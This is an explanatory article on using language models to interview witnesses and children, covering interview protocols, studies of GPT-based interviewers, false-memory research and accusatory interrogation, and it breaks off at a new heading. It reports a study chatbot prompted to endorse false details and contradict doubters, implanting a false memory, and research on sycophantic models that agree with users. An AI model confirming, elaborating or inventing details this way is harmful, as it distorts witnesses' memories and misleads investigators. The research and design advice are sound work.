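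The witness then gives a free account. The interviewer asks her to report everything, however trivial, and doesn't interrupt. Once she has finished, the interviewer asks about particular parts, starting each with an invitation and following the order in which she seems to remember them. The witness may also go through the event in another way, such as backwards from the end, because a new cue can bring back something the first one didn't. The original method included describing the event from someone else's viewpoint, but many interviewers omit this because it may encourage guessing. At the end, the interviewer reviews the account with her so she can correct it, and explains how to get in touch if she remembers more.

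A scripted interviewer can give most of these instructions, but it will have trouble following the witness's own order, since that depends on what she says. A generative interviewer could do this better, unless its operator has also given it a checklist of points to prove, which would lead it to follow the order of the case file instead.

### The NICHD protocol for children

Children need more preparation than adults. *Conversational apprentices* (2016) explains that children depend on adults' prompts to keep a conversation going and are eager to please, which makes them sensitive to hints. An adult's assumptions can enter the child's account through the questions.

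The best-known response is the protocol of the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD), which Sun and colleagues call one of the most thoroughly validated methods. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The interviewer introduces herself and sets ground rules. The child should tell the truth, say "I don't know" instead of guessing, and correct the interviewer if she gets something wrong.
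2. The interviewer builds rapport by inviting the child to talk about things he or she enjoys.
3. The child practises on a neutral event, such as a recent birthday. The interviewer uses the same open invitations that she will use later, so the child learns to give long answers.
4. The interviewer introduces the main subject without naming any allegation, for example with "Tell me why you came to talk to me today." If the child does not bring it up, her prompts become more specific in small steps.
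5. Once the child mentions an event, the interviewer asks for everything that happened. She follows up with cued invitations in the child's own words, and then with directive questions.
6. The interviewer takes a break to check what is missing. Any option-posing questions that she cannot avoid come after it.
7. She closes the interview on a neutral subject.

Other protocols are similar. Department of Justice Canada's *Child forensic interviewing* also describes mostly open questions, a break, follow-up questions and a respectful closure.

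The protocol assumes some control over the room. An American interviewer in *Improving Interviews with Children in Abuse Cases* called having another person present "the kiss of death", because interviewers cannot control what that person does or says. Software that questions a child at home cannot keep a parent from listening or helping.

Teaching interviewers a protocol does not ensure that they use it. Sun and colleagues note that interviewers who know the value of open questions may still rely on closed ones. Structured protocols combined with extensive feedback have produced large improvements, but these can fade quickly once the feedback ends. The 2021 review also describes Korean police officers who said they were asking open questions, as their guidelines required, but were not.

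### Language models and child witnesses

Sun and colleagues tested whether a language model would follow the guidelines better than people do. They showed 78 children aged 6 to 8 a video of up to 90 seconds in which a man and a child interacted. The interaction included photography and some physical contact, which could look suspicious in another context. Untrained university students questioned 38 of the children over a video call. For the other 40, an assistant typed the child's answers into ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, and read its questions aloud.

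The model and the students received the same guidelines, including an instruction to always try to use open questions. Of the model's 435 questions, 274 were closed and only one was open. The students asked 27 open questions out of 872. Recommended questions, which include both open and directive ones, averaged 29 percent of each interview for the model and 27 percent for the students, a difference that was not statistically significant.

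ChatGPT asked about 11 questions per child, while the students asked 23. Children told ChatGPT 8.5 different correct details on average, compared with 7.5 for the students, again not a significant difference, so ChatGPT obtained about twice as many correct details per question. But it tended to stop once it had some information, and in both groups the children reported only about a tenth of the details in the video.

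The title of Åbo Akademi University's press release, *Groundbreaking study finds AI driven interviews with children may boost accuracy*, overstates the result. Between 87 and 90 percent of the details the children reported were correct, regardless of who wrote the questions.

The guidelines were also a poor briefing. They mentioned that abused children are often reluctant to talk, and that the game in the video might have involved photographs. So the interviewers started with a suspicion of abuse and a possible detail of it, although the video the children had watched was harmless. Because both groups had the same guidelines, the experiment cannot show what effect this had.

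Järvilehto and colleagues tested a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, on two tasks. In one, it read 100 short excerpts from interviews in four cases of suspected child abuse and wrote the next question for each. Open invitations made up 67.8 percent of its questions, compared with 5.4 percent for 60 people with a background in psychology. Option-posing questions made up 3.7 percent of the model's questions and 31.4 percent of those written by the 60 people.

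These figures came from the model's second attempt. On its first, with the same written guidance as the humans, it produced 10.2 percent invitations and 33.4 percent option-posing questions. The researchers then cut the explanations and gave it examples of recommended and non-recommended questions. The humans never received that version, and they could not look back at their guidance while working. The psychologists also had no specific training in investigative interviewing. So the result is good evidence that examples help a model, but not that the model outperforms expert interviewers. The count also excluded suggestive questions, which require wider context to classify, so some of the invitations may have been leading.

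In the other task, GPT-4 interviewed 16 simulated children live in Japanese for about ten minutes each, with an assistant passing messages between the model and the avatars. Each avatar had nine relevant details and revealed them in a fixed order, with the four decisive ones last. The researchers compared GPT-4 with students, psychologists and police officers who had done the same exercise, some after receiving feedback on earlier practice interviews.

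| Interviewer | Recommended questions | Non-recommended questions | Share recommended | Correct details | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.69 | 17.69 | 33% | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| Students before feedback | 8.13 | 8.75 | 48% | 2.38 | 2.63 |
| Professionals before feedback | 12.25 | 14.50 | 46% | 3.06 | 2.31 |
| Professionals after feedback | 18.75 | 6.81 | 73% | 5.38 | 0.94 |

Each share is the average number of recommended questions divided by the average total, so GPT-4's is 8.69 out of 26.38. Professionals who had received feedback did far better, at 18.75 out of 25.56, but those who had not were not significantly better than GPT-4 on any question measure.

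GPT-4 produced the fewest wrong details, probably because it hardly discussed the suspected abuse. On average it obtained fewer than two of the nine details and did not get close to the decisive ones. The size of the gap in question quality is somewhat uncertain, because software classified the model's questions while people classified those asked by humans. When human coders rechecked a sample, they agreed with the software 76.5 percent of the time.

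### Why good single questions did not make a good interview

In the excerpts, a human interviewer had already steered the child towards the subject, so the model only had to word a follow-up to the last answer. In the live interviews, it had to choose the topic after every answer, and the avatars often changed the subject. When one said that it loved anime, GPT-4 asked what kind it had been watching, and they ended up discussing the penguins in *Madagascar*. When an avatar said "I don't know", the model reassured it that it didn't have to talk, then moved on or ended the interview.

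Järvilehto and colleagues think the model's training may explain this. Developers train chatbots to respond helpfully to whatever the user brings up, but an interviewer has to pursue a purpose that a reluctant child may not share. Telling the model to persist could create a different problem, because a child who hears the same subject raised four times may conclude that the interviewer expects a particular answer.

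Mistakes also build up in a live interview. A confusing question gets a poor answer, and the model then has to base its next question on that answer. In the excerpt task, a bad question did not change the next excerpt.

Some of the gap may also reflect differences in instructions or language. The final prompt for the live interviews contained rules but no sample questions, although samples had made such a difference with the excerpts. The live interviews were in Japanese, while the excerpts were in English.

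The first experiment in *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) separated building rapport from asking about the event. Either a language model or a human composed the rapport questions, and the children then answered standard questions about a mock event. When the model composed the rapport questions, children talked more, gave more detailed answers, and later recalled the event more accurately. They liked both kinds of interviewer equally.

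In the second experiment, the rapport phase was standard and the questions about the event varied. The model produced fewer questions than trained human interviewers did, and fewer open ones. The children gave more correct details per question from the model, but they also made more errors about central details, such as who did what to whom. In a criminal case, these errors could matter more than the extra information. Whether a human or an avatar presented the questions made no significant difference in either experiment.

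*Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), a summary from HEUNI, the UN-affiliated crime-prevention institute, says the study points towards AI that complements trained professionals. The results suggest having the software build rapport and a person ask about the event. Talking about hobbies also requires no case information, so the software would have none to leak in that phase.

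### Writing the instructions

For the live task, Järvilehto and colleagues first gave GPT-4 long prompts that included interviewing guidelines and protocols. It responded with long, complicated questions that often had several parts. A much shorter prompt worked better. In it, the researchers told the model to ask one short, open question at a time, focus on a single detail, and follow up to check accuracy and consistency. They also included the rule "Do not ever ask leading questions."

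The model still asked one child whether the teacher ever touched them during soccer or at other times. Unless the child had already mentioned touching, the model introduced the allegation.

A model instructed not to ask leading questions also needs a way to recognise them, and whether a question is leading depends on what the witness has already said. A model given both the case summary and the witness's answers must track where each detail came from, much as a witness does in source monitoring.

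Other parts of the prompt worked against the ban. The prompt called the model a "victim interview question generator", although some of the avatars represented children who had not been abused. It allowed the model to include background information in its questions. Its instruction to verify accuracy also invited yes/no questions, since the obvious way to check a fact is to state it and ask if it is right. An operator should read the whole prompt for assumptions like these, starting with the role it gives the system.

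It is better to give the model a rule that someone can check, such as mentioning a person, object or action only if the witness has already mentioned it or it is on a short approved list. Software or a human could compare each question with the transcript before the witness hears it. The prompt should also include good and bad sample questions, as in the excerpt task. Järvilehto and colleagues could not stop their models from using "could you" and "do you" through prompting alone, so a separate filter may have to catch some phrases.

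The operator can also limit how much of the wording the model composes. The personality interviewer in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) covers ten fixed topics, then asks three to five follow-up questions that quote the participant's own words. For a witness interview, the operator could also fix the wording of the opening invitations and let the model write only the cued ones. Giving the model a short instruction for each phase might also avoid the problems of one long protocol prompt. The system has to quote exactly, because if a witness says it might have been a bottle, replying "You mentioned the bottle" treats her guess as a fact.

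The named models in the child-interview studies are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, which Järvilehto and colleagues also tried on the excerpts. All date from 2023 or earlier, and current models follow long instructions much better, so the long protocol prompt deserves another test before anyone treats its failure as a general rule. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) offers a useful design for such tests, though its interviews are about software requirements. It compares questions by GPT-4o, a somewhat newer model, with those of human analysts when both are told to avoid a specific common mistake. Newer models can still make mistakes, as the mid-2025 voice interviewer did when it kept asking multi-part questions.

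Better instructions should prevent exchanges like this one. Suppose the file on the pub fight says a man in a green jacket hit the victim with a bottle. A fully briefed system asks a witness, "Did you see the man in the green jacket hit him with the bottle?" She says she thinks so, because there was glass everywhere. It asks how many times he swung it, and she says maybe twice. The record now contains a green jacket, a bottle and two blows, but the witness herself brought up only the glass.

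A system that has not been given the file says, "Tell me everything you saw and heard outside the pub, from the beginning." The witness describes shouting, a man falling and glass on the pavement. The system replies, "You said a man fell. Tell me more about that", and she says that someone in a dark coat pushed him. When asked to say more about the glass, she says it was already there when she came outside. The system waits until then to ask where she was standing and how well she could see. The detectives have to find out why her account conflicts with the file on the coat, the bottle and the blow, a conflict they would not have known about after the first interview.

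## Responding to answers without confirming or correcting them

If a witness to the pub fight says she thinks the man's coat was dark and the system replies, "Yes, that fits what we have", it gives her confirmatory feedback. If it replies, "Other people saw a green jacket", it gives her a reason to change her answer. Either reply contaminates her account, even if the question was open and well worded.

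A scripted interviewer confirms or corrects an answer only if someone wrote that reply into the script, but a generative interviewer could do so after any answer.

### What confirmation does to a witness

In 2001 the psychologist Maria Zaragoza and colleagues showed people a film and then required them to answer questions about things that had not happened in it, so they made up answers. The interviewer told them that some of these answers were correct and responded neutrally to the others. A week later, participants were more likely to remember the confirmed inventions as part of the film than the others, and were more confident about them. One to two months later, they were also more likely to mention the confirmed ones without prompting.

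These people had been guessing, and a few words of confirmation made some of their guesses seem like things they had seen. *Increasing false recognition rates with confirmatory feedback* (2003) raises the open question of whether confirmation in such experiments changes how people picture the invented events or only what they believe about them.

Two experiments by Rich et al. extended the finding to accounts that people give in their own words. Participants had to invent events during an interview, and the interviewer responded either neutrally or with confirmation such as "that's right!" A week later, those who had received confirmation included more of the invented events when they freely described what they had witnessed. So inviting a free account at a second interview does not remove false details introduced at the first. The witness may volunteer them, and a detective who knows that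 free accounts are usually the most accurate may trust them more as a result.

Confirmation also changes how witnesses describe the act of witnessing. *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) describes experiments from 1998 in which Wells and Bradfield asked people to pick a culprit from a line-up that did not include him, so everyone picked the wrong person. The experimenter told some of them, "Good, you identified the suspect." They remembered being more certain when they made the choice than people who heard nothing. The feedback also affected their reports of how good a view they had, how closely they had paid attention and how well they had made out the face.

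The US Supreme Court has told judges to consider a witness's certainty, view and attention when they assess an identification. A single sentence of praise can make a mistaken witness look better on all three. *The Eyewitness Post-Identification Feedback Effect 15 Years Later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) combined experiments with a total of 7,000 participants and found this effect robust. Slides prepared for the National Academies give its size as 0.58 standard deviations for view and 0.48 for attention, which psychologists would call medium-sized.

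This effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* studied 134 witnesses to real crimes at an identification suite in the United Kingdom. Before the witnesses learned whether they had picked the suspect, their answers to several questions reliably distinguished those who had picked the suspect from those who had picked a filler, an innocent person included in the lineup. Feedback then changed what they said about their own memories.

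Delaying the feedback or the questions about certainty and attention by two days made no difference to the effect, though Wells and colleagues had expected a delay to weaken it. They tested 253 students who had watched a one-minute video of a man dropping a bomb down an air shaft and then identified the wrong man. In a 1999 experiment, having witnesses think privately for three minutes about their certainty, view and attention before they got any feedback largely erased the effect, probably because it gave them an opinion of their own to recall later. An interviewer could achieve something similar by asking the witness how sure she is before anyone reacts to her answer.

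### A chatbot that endorsed false answers

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment on feedback from an AI interviewer, reported in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They recruited 200 adults online and showed them a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a shop. They then had the participants play Pac-Man for a few minutes and divided them into four groups of 50. One group answered no questions at this stage. Another filled in a survey of 25 yes/no questions, five of them misleading. The other two groups got the same 25 questions from what the researchers called an AI police chatbot, scripted for one group and generative for the other.

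Each misleading question presented a false detail as background to its actual subject. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Elizabeth Loftus, who worked on the study, told The Atlantic that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory (*Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*).

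The scripted chatbot went straight to the next question after each answer. The generative chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, commented on the answer first. When a participant said yes to the camera question, the chatbot said the answer was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

After playing more Pac-Man, everyone rated 25 statements about the video from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Five of these, the critical items, were about the false details. Any rating of a critical item on the "yes" side of the midpoint counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 participants took the same test again.

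| Group | Critical items accepted immediately | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the immediate test, the generative chatbot produced significantly more false memories than the survey, the scripted chatbot or no questioning. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey. Adding replies therefore increased false memories, while putting the questions in a chat window with a police label had no clear effect of its own.

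Chan and colleagues also looked for traits that made people susceptible. False memories were more common among people who were less used to chatbots but more experienced with AI in general, and among those more interested in crime investigations. Finding the AI trustworthy did not predict false memories. The researchers tested 17 possible predictors, so another study would need to confirm these patterns before anyone used them to screen witnesses.

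### What the 36.4 percent means

The 36.4 percent figure is the share of false details that people in the generative group accepted, an average of 1.82 out of five. It is easy to misread as the share of people the chatbot misled, and Chan and colleagues sometimes word it that way. The MIT Media Lab, where most of the team worked, correctly describes it in its own summary as a share of responses.

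Some of those errors would have happened anyway, since people who were not questioned accepted 10.8 percent of the false details. The difference between the two groups was 25.6 percentage points immediately after the interview and 16.4 a week later. It narrowed because the group with no questioning had got worse, while the generative group had not recovered. The decline in the group with no questioning was perhaps partly because its members had read about the tattoo and the car in the first test.

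The other groups also caught up a little. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that after a week the generative chatbot group still led the group that was not questioned by more than chance would explain, but that its lead over the survey and scripted chatbot groups could be due to chance. The immediate lead over the scripted chatbot group (p = 0.04) is also uncertain, because the paper names two different corrections for multiple comparisons and the result might not be significant under the stricter one.

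The researchers had instructed the chatbot in this experiment to mislead, though much of the press coverage treated the experiment as evidence of what chatbots do to memory. They prompted it to describe a participant's answer as "in line with the evidence" if the answer was correct or matched the false detail. If the participant rejected the false detail, the chatbot was to reply that the answer was not in line with the evidence or with what most people had said. The researchers also encouraged it to elaborate.

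In one exchange, the chatbot asked whether a customer got down on the ground when "the robber with the tattoo" threatened him. No robber had a tattoo, and the participant wrote that they were not sure there had been one. The chatbot replied, "Your response does not coincide with the records we have." It said that the tattoo might have been hard to notice and that only a small percentage of people had observed it. On the test afterwards, the participant reported seeing a tattoo.

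The participant may have come to picture a tattoo or may simply have believed the police records, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two. The test offered no reward for accuracy and no warning that the chatbot might have been wrong, so someone who trusted the chatbot had good reason to say yes without remembering anything. The test a week later did not involve the chatbot, which makes politeness a less likely explanation, but people could still believe what it had told them or remember how they had answered before.

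The confidence results are also harder to interpret than they look. Chan and colleagues report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high after the generative chatbot as after no questioning (1.02 compared with 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3). A "yes" counted as at least 1, so an average below 1 must include zeros for people who reported no false memories. A group's average therefore rises when more of its members have any false memory, even if nobody becomes more confident in one.

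The experiment does show that when the interviewer is software, its false replies can add to the harm of its leading questions. A badly configured system that compares each answer with a mistaken case file and tells the witness the result would do much the same thing.

### False details in an ordinary conversation

A chatbot can also mislead people without pretending to have evidence. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then assigned them to one of five conditions: doing nothing further, reading an honest summary, reading a misleading summary, discussing the article with an honest chatbot, or discussing it with a misleading one. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the articles were about Thai elections, drug development and shoplifting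 in the United Kingdom, and that the chatbot ran on GPT-4o. The misleading chatbot mixed false points with true ones.

Participants then answered yes, no or unsure to 15 questions about what the article had contained, five of them about the false points. Those who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported more false memories and fewer correct ones than any other group, including those who had read the same kind of misinformation in a summary. According to the abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that its effect was too small to rule out chance.

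People who had talked to the misleading chatbot also had the least confidence in their recollections, although confirmatory feedback usually raises confidence. Perhaps contradictory information unsettled them, whereas the police chatbot had kept assuring people that their answers fitted the evidence. The study tested memory for an article immediately after the conversation, so it is only indirect evidence about witnesses, but it suggests that a witness may not notice one false detail among several accurate ones.

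In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real interview because they did not tell their chatbot to deceive anyone. They showed 28 people a 36-second video of a convenience store robbery, waited 15 minutes and then asked them to write a witness statement with help from GPT-4. Thirteen people used the model without added instructions. The other fifteen used a version with instructions based on guidance for questioning eyewitnesses. It asked open follow-up questions about details the person had already mentioned, such as what colour a vehicle was, and avoided leading ones, such as whether it was red.

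An hour later, both groups averaged 24.2 correct answers on a 50-question test. No group wrote without GPT-4, and nobody took the test before using it, so it is unclear whether either version helped or harmed memory. People who had used the default model judged the intruder more harshly. In the guided group, but not the default group, people who felt they had a clear grasp of the event tended to score higher on the test. These differences are tentative because the study had so few people and made so many comparisons.

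The interviews with participants are more useful for designing replies. The default model added a voice to one participant's account of a silent video. The participant noticed and had it corrected, but left in other added details because they were not sure whether those were wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that people could spot inventions such as a sound or a fire, but were unsure about the number of people in the shop and the colour of their clothes. Police need those details, and witnesses find it hard to reject a false one that fits the scene.

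An interviewer that never comments on accuracy can still seem to confirm an answer, unless it has explained beforehand that it has no information about what happened. One participant in the guided group assumed that an answer was right because the chatbot "didn't say I was wrong", but the model had no information about what was in the video.

### The robot that did not mislead anyone

Some evidence also suggests that machines might be safer interviewers than people. In *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers* (Bethel, Eakin and colleagues, 2013), 101 participants watched a slideshow of a crime. A person or a small humanoid robot called NAO then interviewed them, with or without misleading information. The misleading information impaired memory by 0.83 standard deviations when a person delivered it, but had no significant effect when the robot did.

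Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* (2013) describes the slides, in which a man stole money and a calculator from a drawer while pretending to fix a chair. Misleading questions about objects that were not there reduced accuracy by 40 percent when a human asked them. The human and robot interviewers used identical scripts, and Bethel said the team had even told the humans to be as robotic as possible. A hidden person controlled the robot, so it was not an AI interviewer.

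The groups had only about 24 people each, so although the result was non-significant, the published statistics are compatible with the robot's misinformation having anything from no effect to an effect of about two thirds of a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, the difference between the robot and the human falls just short of conventional significance. Other evidence suggests that a robot's misinformation can affect memory. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a social robot that gave people false information influenced their memories about as much as a human did. In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people read a misleading witness statement supposedly prepared by a robot, and they were equally misled whether the robot looked human, mechanical or something in between.

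The robot's lack of responsiveness may explain why it misled people less, if it did. Buchanan's undergraduate thesis, *Reducing social demands in child eyewitness memory using robot interviewers* (2017), analysed interviews from a later experiment with children, in which misleading information again impaired memory when it came from a human but not from a robot. Although both interviewers followed the NICHD protocol for child witnesses, the human asked more questions, gave the children more affirmation and encouraged them more with gestures and expressions. The human also brought more prior knowledge into the interview, which broke a rule of the protocol. The robot could not easily improvise any of this.

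If that explanation is right, the robot protected witnesses because it was bad at conversation. Modern generative interviewers are good at it, so a police force can learn little about them from the robot results. Those results do fit with Chan and colleagues' finding that a scripted chatbot misled people no more than a paper-style survey did. Both suggest that a machine does less harm if it asks its questions without reacting to the answers.

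### How a model could do this without instructions

Operators rarely tell an interviewer to endorse false answers, but a language model may do so anyway because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users that comes partly from training. Developers adjust their models according to people's ratings of the replies. Tech Policy Press' *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement* explains that users tend to rate sycophantic systems higher and use them more. Adjusting a model to please users can therefore make it more agreeable.

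Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 leading models with people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. Participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and rated its replies as better. The researchers conclude that companies have little incentive to fix the problem, writing that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame*, 2026).

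That research concerns advice about users' own conduct. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studied people trying to find out a fact, which is closer to a witness's position. With help from an AI system, 557 people tried to discover the hidden rule behind a series of numbers. An ordinary model did about as much to inflate people's confidence and keep them from finding the rule as a model told to be sycophantic. People given examples chosen without regard to their guesses were five times as likely to find it.

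Batista and Griffiths argue that even a perfectly rational person would become overconfident if the evidence he receives depends on what he already believes and he doesn't realise it. The witness who described a dark coat is in a similar position. Suppose she is 60 percent sure of the colour. She assumes that the system has seen the file and would say "that fits" nine times out of ten if she were right and twice out of ten if she were wrong. On that assumption, hearing "that fits" should make her 87 percent sure, since (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87. But if the system says "that fits" to everyone, its reply contains no information and she should still be 60 percent sure, so her overconfidence comes from a false assumption about the interviewer and not from faulty reasoning.

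The police chatbot in Chan and colleagues' experiment contradicted people who doubted the tattoo, whereas a purely sycophantic one would have agreed with them. Chan and colleagues call sycophancy a critical factor in their results, but their design combined agreement with contradiction, elaboration and claims about evidence, so it cannot show how much agreement alone contributed. A sycophantic interviewer would mostly strengthen what the witness already thought, including her mistakes. It would be more likely to add new errors when it elaborated on her answers, as the default model did when it mentioned a voice although the video was silent.

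The most direct evidence may come from Milne and May, who report that in their ongoing research, AI systems that validate and elaborate on people's accounts significantly reduced recall accuracy and increased errors. Their article gives no numbers and does not describe the experiments, so readers cannot judge how large the effect was or whether the systems had instructions to behave that way.

The case against using a generative interviewer without restrictions on how it responds to answers is therefore an inference, though a well-supported one. Human interviewers who confirm answers distort memory and confidence, a chatbot instructed to confirm false answers increases false reports, and ordinary models tend to agree with people. No experiment has had an ordinary model interview witnesses to an event, counted how often it endorses their mistakes and measured the effect on their memories.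 Newer models may be less sycophantic, and a model acting as an interviewer may behave differently from one giving advice. Meanwhile, an operator can count the confirming replies in its own system's transcripts.

### Replies that give nothing away

A good reply only lets the witness know that the system has received her answer and that she can continue. It is the same whether her answer is true, false or a guess. The table gives examples from the pub fight.

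| What the witness says | A reply that could change the account | A neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I think his coat was dark." | "Yes, that fits what we have." | "You said you think his coat was dark. Tell me more about him." |
| "I don't know who started it." | "Most people remember that part." | "That's fine. What else do you remember?" |
| "There wasn't any bottle." | "Our records mention a bottle." | "Thank you. Please go on." |
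| "Did the others see a bottle too?" | "Yes, two of them did." | "I can't tell you about other people's accounts. I need only what you remember." |
| "He kicked him, and I just stood there." | "That kick could be important evidence." | "Take your time. We can stop whenever you like." |

A witness may take "right", "good" or "exactly" as confirmation even when the interviewer means only "I heard you". An operator can avoid such words by having the software choose each acknowledgement from a short fixed list, so that the model writes only the question that follows. If the software chooses without regard to the content of the answer, the acknowledgement cannot reveal whether the answer was correct. The system should also tell the witness at the start that it was not there, that it doesn't know what happened and that its replies will never mean she is right or wrong. This has to be true, which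 is another reason to keep the case file out of the opening phase.

A neutral interviewer can still be warm. Guidelines for interviewing children recommend a supportive manner, because children who feel safe tend to disclose more and report more accurately. Support becomes a problem when it follows some answers and not others. If a child hears "You're doing really well" after mentioning a touch and nothing after denying one, she can work out which answer the interviewer prefers. An AI interviewer should praise effort at regular points, such as after the practice conversation, and keep the same tone whatever the child says about the event. If it has a voice or an avatar, the operator also has to check for pauses, nods and changes of tone, which a written transcript will not contain.

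The system should accept "I don't know" as it would any other answer. The participants in Zaragoza's experiment had to invent details because the interviewer would not let them leave a question unanswered, and confirmation then made the inventions more convincing. The system should say in advance that not knowing is acceptable, and move on the first time a witness says it. It should not suggest possible answers or mention that other witnesses remembered. If the topic matters, a human can return to it later with an open question.

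The system should not elaborate on a witness's answers. If a witness mentions a camera, for example, the system should not speculate about what the camera recorded or why that would help the police. It also should not respond to a description by generating an image and asking whether it looks right, because the image could create false memories. The MIT Media Lab reports an experiment with 200 people in which AI-generated videos made from AI-edited photographs led to about twice as many false memories as the unedited photographs.

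The system should wait until the witness's full account is on record before comparing it with other evidence or asking questions based on the case file. If her own answers conflict, the system can quote both and ask her to explain, but it shouldn't suggest which is correct. For example, it could say, "You said you were inside when he fell, and you also said you saw him fall. Tell me more about that."

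Before anyone tells a witness about other evidence, the system should record how sure she is of each important detail. Research on line-ups suggests that it should also have her think about how well she could see and how much attention she was paying. It should ask about every important detail in the same words, because if it asks "How sure are you?" only about details that conflict with the file, she can tell that something is wrong.

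Warnings are a weaker safeguard than neutral replies. The research on misinformation found that they work most reliably when people get them before the false information. In their second experiment, Rich et al. specifically warned participants about the misleading interview before asking for a free account, but confirmatory feedback still increased false recall. Overall false recall was lower than in the first experiment, which gave no warning, but this compares separate experiments. Chan and colleagues recommend research on explicit warnings for AI systems but did not test any.

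An operator can reasonably open every interview by warning the witness that a question may contain a mistake and asking her to say so if it does. If a transcript later shows that the system confirmed a wrong answer, the next interviewer should tell the witness that the system had no basis for confirming it. The interviewer should not expect this to restore her original memory, and should pass on the transcript with both her first answer and the system's reply intact.

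## How accusatory questioning produces false confessions

Accusatory interrogation presumes that the suspect is guilty and aims at a confession, whereas a witness interview usually aims to find out what happened. Its best-known form is the Reid technique, which the American polygraph examiner John E. Reid developed in the 1940s. Hundreds of thousands of investigators have trained in it, according to *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a research review by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025). The evidence on the effects of accusatory interrogation comes from human interrogators, but software that questions suspects could use most of the same tactics.

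### The Reid technique

The technique begins with an interview to judge whether the suspect is lying. The investigator asks 15 to 20 questions designed to provoke revealing reactions. He treats slouching and looking away as signs of deception, along with answers such as a refusal to guess who committed the crime.

Such judgements are barely better than guesses. Kassin and colleagues report that people without training distinguish lies from truth about 54 percent of the time, and that training and experience do not significantly improve accuracy. When researchers tested Reid's own questions, the answers did not predict guilt. Suppose half of the people interviewed are guilty, and the investigator judges 54 percent of each group correctly. If he interrogates everyone he judges guilty, 46 percent of the people he interrogates will be innocent.

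Once the investigator decides that the suspect is lying, he begins a nine-step interrogation in a private room. He opens by stating flatly that the suspect did it. He then develops a "theme", a story that excuses the crime or makes it seem less serious, while cutting off denials and rebutting objections. This leads to the "alternative question", which offers the suspect two versions of the crime, one much worse than the other, such as "Are you a cold-blooded killer or was this an accident?" Either answer is an admission, which the investigator then gets the suspect to expand into a full confession.

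Presuming guilt can also make suspects seem guilty. In a 2003 experiment, Kassin and others led some mock interrogators to expect a guilty suspect. Those interrogators asked more incriminating questions and tried harder to get a confession. Their suspects sounded defensive as a result, and people who later heard the recordings judged them guilty even when they were innocent.

### How interrogation changes the cost of confessing

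An innocent suspect at first has good reason to deny the crime, because a confession could send him to prison and the truth should clear him. Accusatory tactics can make confessing seem like the better choice.

Isolation makes it harder to keep denying. Reid's manual advises questioning the suspect alone, away from family and friends, and trainers recommend a small, bare, windowless room. Confessing may look like the only way out, and people tend to give more weight to immediate relief than to a punishment that is months away. Lack of sleep also raises the risk of a false confession. In a 2016 experiment, people who had stayed awake all night were more likely to sign one the next morning than people who had slept.

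Maximisation makes denial seem hopeless. The interrogator accuses the suspect, rejects denials, exaggerates the seriousness of the situation and sometimes claims to have evidence that does not exist. Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his parents unconscious in pools of blood. After several hours of accusations and denials, a detective told him that his father had woken up in hospital and named him as the attacker. His father had never regained consciousness. Tankleff confessed, and it took him 18 years to clear his name.

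Minimisation makes the consequences of confessing seem less serious. The interrogator offers sympathy and excuses, perhaps by blaming the victim or suggesting that the crime was an accident, and does not have to promise anything. In 1991 Kassin and McNall had people read different versions of a real murder interrogation. Readers expected a lighter sentence when the detective blamed the victim than when he neither blamed the victim nor made a promise. In a 2020 study by Luke and Alceste, similar remarks lowered the sentence readers expected, although the readers did not think the detective had promised anything.

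The tactics are most dangerous in combination. Suppose an innocent man thinks that if he keeps denying the crime, he has a 5 percent chance of a ten-year sentence. His expected sentence is half a year if he denies it and ten years if he confesses. The detective then falsely claims to have his fingerprints, and the man raises his estimate of the chance of conviction to 90 percent. Denial now carries an expected sentence of nine years, still slightly better than confessing. But if the detective also leads him to believe that he would get only two years for an accident, he will correctly calculate from this false information that confessing would save him seven years. Confessing would also seem to spare him another night in the room.

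Innocence can also make confessing seem less risky, because innocent people expect the truth to come out. In a 2004 mock-crime experiment, 81 percent of innocent participants gave up their rights to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36 percent of guilty ones. Perillo and Kassin later accused innocent people of crashing a computer and told some of them that it had recorded their keystrokes. This bluff, which should frighten only the guilty, made innocent people more likely to confess, apparently because they expected the recording to clear them.

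### Voluntary, compliant and internalised confessions

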